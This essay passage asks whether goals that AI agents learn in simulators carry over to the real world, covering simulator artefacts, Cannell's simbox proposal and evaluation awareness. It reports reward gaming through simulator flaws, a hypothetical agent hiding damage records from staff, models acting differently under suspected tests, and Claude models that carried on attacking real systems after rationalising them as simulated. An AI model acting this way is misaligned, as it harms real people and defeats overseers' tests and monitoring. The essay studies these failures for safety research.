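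Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, obtained a more favourable result. They fine-tuned six video models on rendered lamps that hung from a ceiling during an earthquake. Nothing in the training objective stated a physical law. A real pendulum takes slightly longer to swing when it swings further, approximately according to

$$T(\theta_0) \approx T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

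where θ₀ is the largest angle in radians and Tₙ is the period of a very small swing. The period at 60° is about 7% longer than at 10°. This effect was barely visible in training, where the corresponding correction made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Even so, five of the six models reproduced it when they first saw two seconds of a correct swing.

Earlier work by Kang and colleagues had suggested that video models imitate the closest training example instead of learning a law. Li and colleagues used the lamps to check this. The effective pendulum lengths in training ran from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the team also tested 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied its nearest example would swing those two lamps as if they were 0.81 and 1.51 metres long. Three of the models went beyond the training range in the right direction every time, which is good evidence that they had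 learned more than a set of examples, at least about pendulums.

The two studies are compatible. Given only one picture of a lamp held at 60°, most of the models failed to reproduce the correct swing, and two left the lamp motionless in mid-air. A model can therefore have learned how a system moves and still infer its current state incorrectly, which is also the main failure Luo and colleagues found.

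Even with a correct history, the fine-tuned model still simulated brief events poorly. When a rocking block hit the floor, the model reproduced only 31% of the sudden drop in the block's rotation speed. Crates break in brief impacts, so an agent trained in a warehouse simulator of this kind could learn that hard impacts are mild, even if the simulated lamps swing correctly.

### Exploiting an artefact and wanting one

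The hide-and-seek players, the evolved creatures and the Doom controller all exploited artefacts, but these cases mostly don't support the separate claim that an agent's goal becomes anchored to an artefact. A goal is anchored to an artefact if the agent would keep pursuing the artefact even when this no longer served any other aim.

To find out, researchers would have to stop an agent's training, then remove the artefact or make it conflict with the intended goal. In the published accounts, developers usually fix the flaw and train the agent again instead, which can change its goal along with its behaviour. The following predictions describe what a test without further training could reveal.

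| Trained agent | New situation | If the artefact was only a means | If the goal is anchored to the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek player | Boxes no longer slide | Looks for another way to reach the hiders | Keeps climbing onto boxes and pushing |
| NetHack agent | The real Oracle is close by | Walks to the Oracle | Goes looking for a yellow mold |
| Minecraft agent | It has materials for a real tool | Makes the tool | Makes the item appear in its inventory |
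| Warehouse agent | Real crates, with no stored number | Handles them gently | Neglects them or looks for a record to keep low |

A failed test would need careful interpretation, because an agent may keep climbing onto boxes out of habit. The simplest explanation of the hide-and-seek players' behavior is that they were trying to find or avoid the other team and had learned false physics. If they kept learning in a real playground, they would soon discover that boxes don't slide when you stand on them and push. Their goal would transfer without their skill at riding boxes. The vibrating creatures and the small Doom controller may have learned only movements that suited a faulty simulator, rather than goals in the richer sense that the transfer prediction requires.

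The NetHack and Minecraft agents are better candidates for anchoring, because they were rewarded whenever the check passed, even if the check was wrong. An agent that wanted to meet the Oracle would have earned less than one that wanted the check to pass. Such goals may not be hard to avoid, though. The Minecraft agent avoided the trap when the researchers started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games, in which people regularly make basic tools.

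The clearest behavioural evidence for anchoring is still that the Keys and Chests agent, without further training, tried to reach the on-screen display of collected keys. But the agent may have been unable to tell the pictures of keys from keys it could pick up.

### Why the damage number is exposed

Goals about the positions of objects are fairly safe from anchoring, since simulated and real positions work in nearly the same way. Anchoring is more likely when the simulator stores the relevant fact as a separate record and calculates the reward from that record, as it does with the damage number in the warehouse. But training favours the number over the condition of the crates only if the two sometimes don't match.

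An overflow like the one in Feldt's aircraft simulation could separate them. Suppose the simulator stores damage as a whole number from 0 to 255, and anything larger rolls over. A knock that adds 256 to an undamaged crate leaves the number at 0. If nothing else in the simulator represents damage, the crate is still undamaged in the simulated world. An agent that throws crates as hard as it can may still want them undamaged, but falsely believe that very hard knocks are harmless. One broken crate in the real warehouse could correct this belief if the agent keeps learning.

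Now suppose the simulator also models the boards, so the crate can lie in pieces while its number is 0. An agent that cares about the boards still carries crates carefully, but one that cares about the number can throw them, which saves time and earns more reward. Training now favours the goal about the number, just as it favoured a false Oracle in NetHack. The more realistic physics made this possible by adding a second version of damage that can differ from the first.

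More capable agents may be more exposed because they are better at finding such disagreements. The researchers who trained the NetHack agent suspected that earlier agents had missed the trick because they explored less. A capable agent may also have a general concept of a record. The company running the real warehouse probably keeps a log of damaged crates, which could be the closest counterpart to the simulator's number. An agent with a goal about records might then hide broken crates from the staff who fill in the log. "Record" may well be a natural abstraction in both worlds, and if so, the transfer prediction would also apply to this unwanted goal.

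### What better simulators can remove

Developers remove many artefacts once they know about them. The team with the sinking creatures increased the damping at the floor, set a minimum body size and adjusted the time steps. The StarCraft team changed what happened at the edge of the map. Ha and Schmidhuber made their copy of Doom more random, so that a movement that had stopped one fireball was less likely to stop the next. Agents that did well in the more random versions generally did better in the original game too. Domain randomisation helps similarly, because a trick that depends on one exact value for friction will fail in most versions of the simulator.

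Developers can also search for errors before an agent finds them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that average accuracy is the wrong target. Suppose a simulator gives one point too many for a manoeuvre that normally occurs once in 100 steps. Over 100 steps, it overrates an ordinary policy by about 1 point, but it overrates a policy that does nothing else by 100. They therefore look for the simulator with the smallest worst-case error:

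$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|$$

M is the real environment, M̂ is the simulator, and V is again the average discounted reward of policy π. One part of the method looks for policies that expose a large difference in V between the two, and the other corrects the simulator there. In tests on control tasks, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered. The method needs data from the real environment, so it can't correct a simulator of a place where nobody has taken measurements.

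Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better policies. Singh made 18 copies of the released robot simulator and fine-tuned them on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the physics model's state better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that mostly failed to walk. A more useful check was to take a policy already known to walk and see how well it walked in each simulator. Warehouse developers could similarly run a careful, proven policy in their simulator and look for crates that break when they shouldn't or stay intact when they should break.

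Fixing one flaw can also expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Randomising a test's inputs doesn't always fix a flaw either. Charles Ofria tested each new mutant digital organism separately to remove those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. After he made the inputs random, they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some still passed.

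Better physics therefore helps mainly by stopping agents from learning false skills. It helps less with the damage number, because a program still has to compute a reward from the state of a crate. Developers could vary that program too, for example by scoring some simulated warehouses on cracked boards, others on lost strength and others on harm to the contents. A goal based on any single measure would then fail in some warehouses. An agent could still learn to care about whichever score the current warehouse uses, but only if it can tell which one is in use.

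## Goals about other agents, learned among simulated ones

Suppose the developers add workers to the simulated warehouse, and the agent loses reward whenever it hurts one. If this goal fails to transfer, the agent could injure real people, which is far worse than breaking crates. People are also a harder case in principle, because a simulated worker may be a short program that plays an animation of pain, whereas a simulated crate breaks in much the same sense as a real one. An agent that understood this could have good reasons to treat simulated and real workers differently, even if it used one concept for both.

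### Cannell's simulated societies

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, made a detailed proposal for teaching AI agents to care about others. He wants to raise agents in closed simulated societies and find out which designs produce altruistic ones. A simbox is a simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "learning others' values or empowerment".

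The agents never learn that their world is simulated. Magic replaces technology, so they can face hard problems and gain dangerous powers without encountering the idea of a computer. Human judges watch from outside and score how each agent treats the others. The scores never enter the simulation, so the agents can't learn to please the judges.

In the largest tests, one agent eventually gains overwhelming power. It can give up its own life to revive and empower all the others, or it can keep its power forever to their detriment. The developers could also copy the losers out of several finished worlds and ask which world they would rather live in.

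Each agent starts out with a selfish drive towards empowerment, which roughly means keeping many options open, because it needs some reason to explore before it knows anything. To predict the other agents, it has to learn what they want, and the design must then switch control from the selfish drive to this model of their wishes. The agent may learn poorly or misunderstand the others if the switch happens too early, and may already be both powerful and selfish if it happens too late.

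### Agency without physics

Cannell thinks the exact physics of a simbox hardly matters, because we can define an intelligent agent without mentioning any particular physics. A warehouse simulator, by contrast, has to get friction roughly right, and Cannell noted in a comment that simulations of nuclear weapons may need precise physics.

Empowerment shows what he means. A common definition is the most information that an agent's choice of action A can carry about the state S′ that follows, starting from the present state s:

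$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A worker who can walk to any of eight places has 3 bits of empowerment, and one locked in a storeroom with two places to stand has 1 bit. The formula doesn't refer to muscles or atoms, so an agent that wanted to raise other agents' empowerment would have the same reason to unlock the door in simulation and in reality.

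But the formula doesn't define what counts as an agent. A conveyor junction that can send a crate to any of 16 bays scores 4 bits, more than the free worker. One commenter objected similarly that a simple animatronic robot can look like an agent, and that an AI would be wrong to try to empower such robots. Cannell replied that people also empathise with animals and imaginary beings, which he attributed to a very general, "arguably overly general", mechanism. Counting too many things as agents seems safer than leaving people out, though an agent that also served conveyor junctions would have less time to help people.

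Cannell also writes that an agent raised in a cartoon world would see only a cartoon reality. It would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would have to accept one with four spatial dimensions. He says this to explain why his agents would be easy to contain, but it is also a reason to doubt that their goals would transfer to our world. Even if the concept of an agent doesn't depend on physics, an agent from the cartoon would still have to recognise people by how they look, sound and move, which may all differ from the cartoon.

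### How a crude detector finds a learned concept

A network that learns the concept of a person could store it anywhere among its billions of connections, so the developers can't connect a goal to it in advance. Cannell thinks evolution faced this problem too and probably solved it by what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching.

The older parts of the brain contain crude inborn detectors. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, another researcher who works on brain-like AI, gives the example of the human face detector, which seems to respond to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. As the newer parts of the brain learn, a circuit there comes to recognise faces much more reliably. The detector and this circuit tend to be active at the same time, and this correlation allows the older circuitry to locate the new circuit and connect to it. The learned concept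 then triggers the inborn reaction, which becomes more accurate as the concept improves.

Cannell gives no formula, but an example shows how a poor detector can find a good concept. Of 1,000 glimpses of a warehouse, 200 show a person. The detector fires in 90% of the glimpses with a person and 5% of those without. One learned circuit responds to people and another to yellow safety vests. In a varied warehouse, the person wears a vest in 150 of the 200 glimpses, and another 50 glimpses show a vest on a hook with nobody there. In a uniform warehouse, everyone wears a vest and there are no spare ones.

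| Training environment | Detector's correlation with "person" | Detector's correlation with "vest" |
|---|---|---|
| Varied warehouse | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Uniform warehouse | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the uniform warehouse, the detector may connect to either circuit. If it connects to the vest circuit, the agent's concern won't extend to a real visitor without a vest.

Cannell compares such failures to imprinting. A gosling normally attaches to its mother, but it may attach to a person if it sees one first. He says that matching has to happen during a critical period and depends on early experience staying close to what the detector evolved for. His account therefore implies that a simulation's physics can be inaccurate only if its designers carefully control whom the young agent meets.

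Byrnes thinks this mechanism is on the right track, but he expects the AI's goal to differ somewhat from the intended one whatever detector and environment the developers choose. He would judge the plan by the goal it produces. He also expects human social instincts to be more complicated than Cannell does, with perhaps 30 separate reactions instead of five. Cannell replied that working out these mechanisms and testing them in simulation is much of the research project. Such tests could reveal a goal that causes bad behaviour among simulated agents, but not one that causes it only among real people.

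Byrnes also questioned whether empowerment is the right target. An AI that wanted people to have as many options as possible wouldn't want them to give up any for the sake of fun or friendship. It might even remove their feelings of trust if contracts helped them cooperate better. Cannell suggested that the AI could aim to empower people by a fixed date, such as 2048, and not care how they used their power afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid that specific problem, provided the goal stayed stable.

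### Carrying over a design instead of a mind

Cannell mainly intends for developers to take an architecture and a training method that produced altruists in simulation and use them to train a new agent in the real world. He said in a comment that the main plan doesn't require the simulated agents' memories or complete networks to leave the simulation. The original proposal does allow exceptions for agents whose expected benefits are high enough compared with the risks.

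This avoids much of the difficulty with the transfer prediction, because the new agent can form its concept of a person from real people. The robot-arm experiments by Gondal and colleagues are also somewhat encouraging, because choices about how to learn transferred from renderings to photographs better than the learned encodings did.

But some of what the simulated agents learned may still carry over to later agents. Cannell suggests finding the circuit that represents other agents' wishes in an agent already raised in simulation, instead of copying the brain's many inborn detectors. The developers would prune this circuit and build it into the next agent as its detector. If that agent grows up among real people, the detector has to work on them too, even though it was trained on simulated agents.

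In the varied warehouse, even a detector that fired for only 30% of people would correlate better with "person" (0.33) than with "vest" (0.23), so the detector doesn't have to work well. But one that had learned to respond to vests would lead to the wrong choice, however reliable it was.

The new agent's early learning may also differ from that of the simulated agents. If it learns from the internet, it will read about millions of people before it interacts with any. A switch from selfishness to altruism that came at the right time in a simulated village might then come too late.

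### Who plays the other people

One commenter asked whether real people would take part in the simulations. If they didn't, the agent wouldn't meet a human until after training, but if they did, someone would have to keep them safe. Cannell answered that people might help in the early stages but weren't essential. He wants the agents to learn to serve many kinds of agent with different values, so that their concern extends beyond any one kind. This is domain randomisation applied to people, and it can cover only the differences the designers think to include.

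The hardware also limits how varied the agents can be. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at normal speed or faster, but only if they shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. He warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind. An agent raised among near-copies of itself might also learn to care only about agents that think as it does, which would exclude humans.

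*Blog post review*, a response on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that a simulated village is probably large enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that only a larger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. This matters because all humans would be outsiders to an agent raised entirely among simulated beings.

Language models can play many human roles convincingly in text, so the tests no longer seem to require digital copies of human minds. A reader of the review had believed they would, because the reader thought the tests would be useless unless the other agents were intelligent and humanlike. Cannell had already suggested a text role-playing game run by a language model as the simplest useful simbox.

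Convincing conversation isn't enough, though. Suppose language models play the warehouse workers, and every simulated worker complains when the agent's arm hits them. Suppose also that in the real warehouse, 40% of injured workers say nothing because they are afraid of losing their jobs. An agent that learned to avoid complaints has the same training record as one that learned to avoid injuries, but in reality it hears from only six of every ten people it hurts. It could reduce complaints further by doing its riskiest work near the workers who are afraid to complain.

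To find such differences, researchers could put real people and their simulated counterparts through the same harmless disputes. They would need to compare the full range of reactions, because simulated people could match the average reaction and still leave out everyone who suffers without complaining.

### Minds without bodies

In comments on the proposal, Cannell says he wants simulated worlds where minds are separate from matter. Nobody there could build a computer or find where their own thoughts physically happen. Another commenter worries about what would happen when such a system left the simulation and discovered that it was part of the physical world. It could then change things about itself that its code had treated as fixed, and its training would not have prepared it for that.

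Cannell replied that people believed for much of history that mind and matter were separate, and that an AI powerful enough to worry about could probably update its beliefs as people did. He added that the main plan transfers only the design. His first answer is reasonable about beliefs, but de Blanc's work on ontological crises shows that it doesn't settle what happens to goals. An agent that wanted to respect other people's choices might never have had to decide whether drugging someone counts as changing their mind or overriding it.

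Transferring only the design doesn't fully answer the objection either. A design can pass every test in a simulated world without brains and still produce an agent that, in our world, would rather change people's wishes than fulfil them. The simulated agents never had that option, so the judges couldn't see whether they would refuse it.

*Blog post review* treats this as a conflict between realism and containment. A poor simulated world might make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours, so we would learn less from its good behaviour. But a world that seemed able to support planet-sized computers would tempt the agent to build one, and the failed attempt might reveal that the world was simulated. Another important test, according to the review, is whether an AI would help people copy their minds into computers faithfully and without pressure. Cannell agreed that this would be harder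 to test in a world without computers.

He doesn't think containment needs to be perfect. In his proposal, he argues that even Einstein, raised in a village around 400 BCE, would at best have become another Pythagoras or Plato. He worries more that the agents will invent religions. An agent that expects judgement after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so the developers can learn little about its goals from its kindness.

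### When the agent can tell the difference

Today's language models have the knowledge that Cannell wants to keep from his agents, because their training data describes simulations and tests. They may also be harder for judges like Cannell's to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in tests before release, several of the properties that help monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening.

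A model can also act on a suspicion that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites audits in which Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

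An agent that can tell simulated people from real ones can use one concept of "person" for both and still treat them differently. The following goals all require that concept.

| Agent's goal | Person it believes is simulated | Person it believes is real |
|---|---|---|
| Protect all people | Protects them | Protects them |
| Protect only real people | May harm them | Protects them |
| Look kind during tests | Protects them if it suspects a test | May harm them |

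If an agent wants to protect only real people, their safety depends on whether it believes they are real. Suppose such an agent gains 10 points for finishing a task and loses 100 if doing so hurts a real person. If it thinks the person is simulated with probability p, it will go ahead whenever the expected loss, 100(1 − p), is less than 10, which is when p is above 0.9. It would therefore hurt a real person it thought was 95% likely to be simulated.

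Several Claude models have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from security tests in which models had to break into a fictional computer network. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet and treated the real systems they found there as part of the exercise.

The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* describes how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The model had first reasoned that this would not be acceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026 and it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities. A model that judges reality by its training data may take the present for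 a simulation, much as Cannell's cartoon agent would have no reason to accept our world as real.

Later tests make it less likely that a mistaken belief alone explains the model's behavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three incidents and a fourth. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from one incident to separate copies of the model. The copies correctly identified 79% of them as signs of a real system, whereas the model had done so for only 1% in its reasoning during the incident. When the researchers changed the transcript so that it plainly described real systems, the model considered real harm a little more likely but still carried on.

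Other models also continued after recognising that a target was real. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in all four of its runs against a real company, and explained the fact away in only two. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes a model in AISI's own testing that went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, decided the consequences were real, and continued.

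The incidents don't directly test whether concern for simulated people would transfer, because these models learned from human text rather than in a simulated society, and their task was to attack something. But the incidents do show that an agent can recognise something as real without treating it more carefully. Models also behaved differently from one another, and an internal research model eventually stopped itself after scanning about 9,000 real targets.

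In published guidance that cheema quotes, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. An agent that followed this rule would protect people without first deciding whether they were simulated. But rewarding good treatment of simulated people can't by itself produce such an agent, because one that only wants to look kind during tests earns the same reward. To tell the two apart, developers need situations that the agent firmly believes are real but in which nobody can get hurt, and these become harder to build as the agent gets better at recognising tests.
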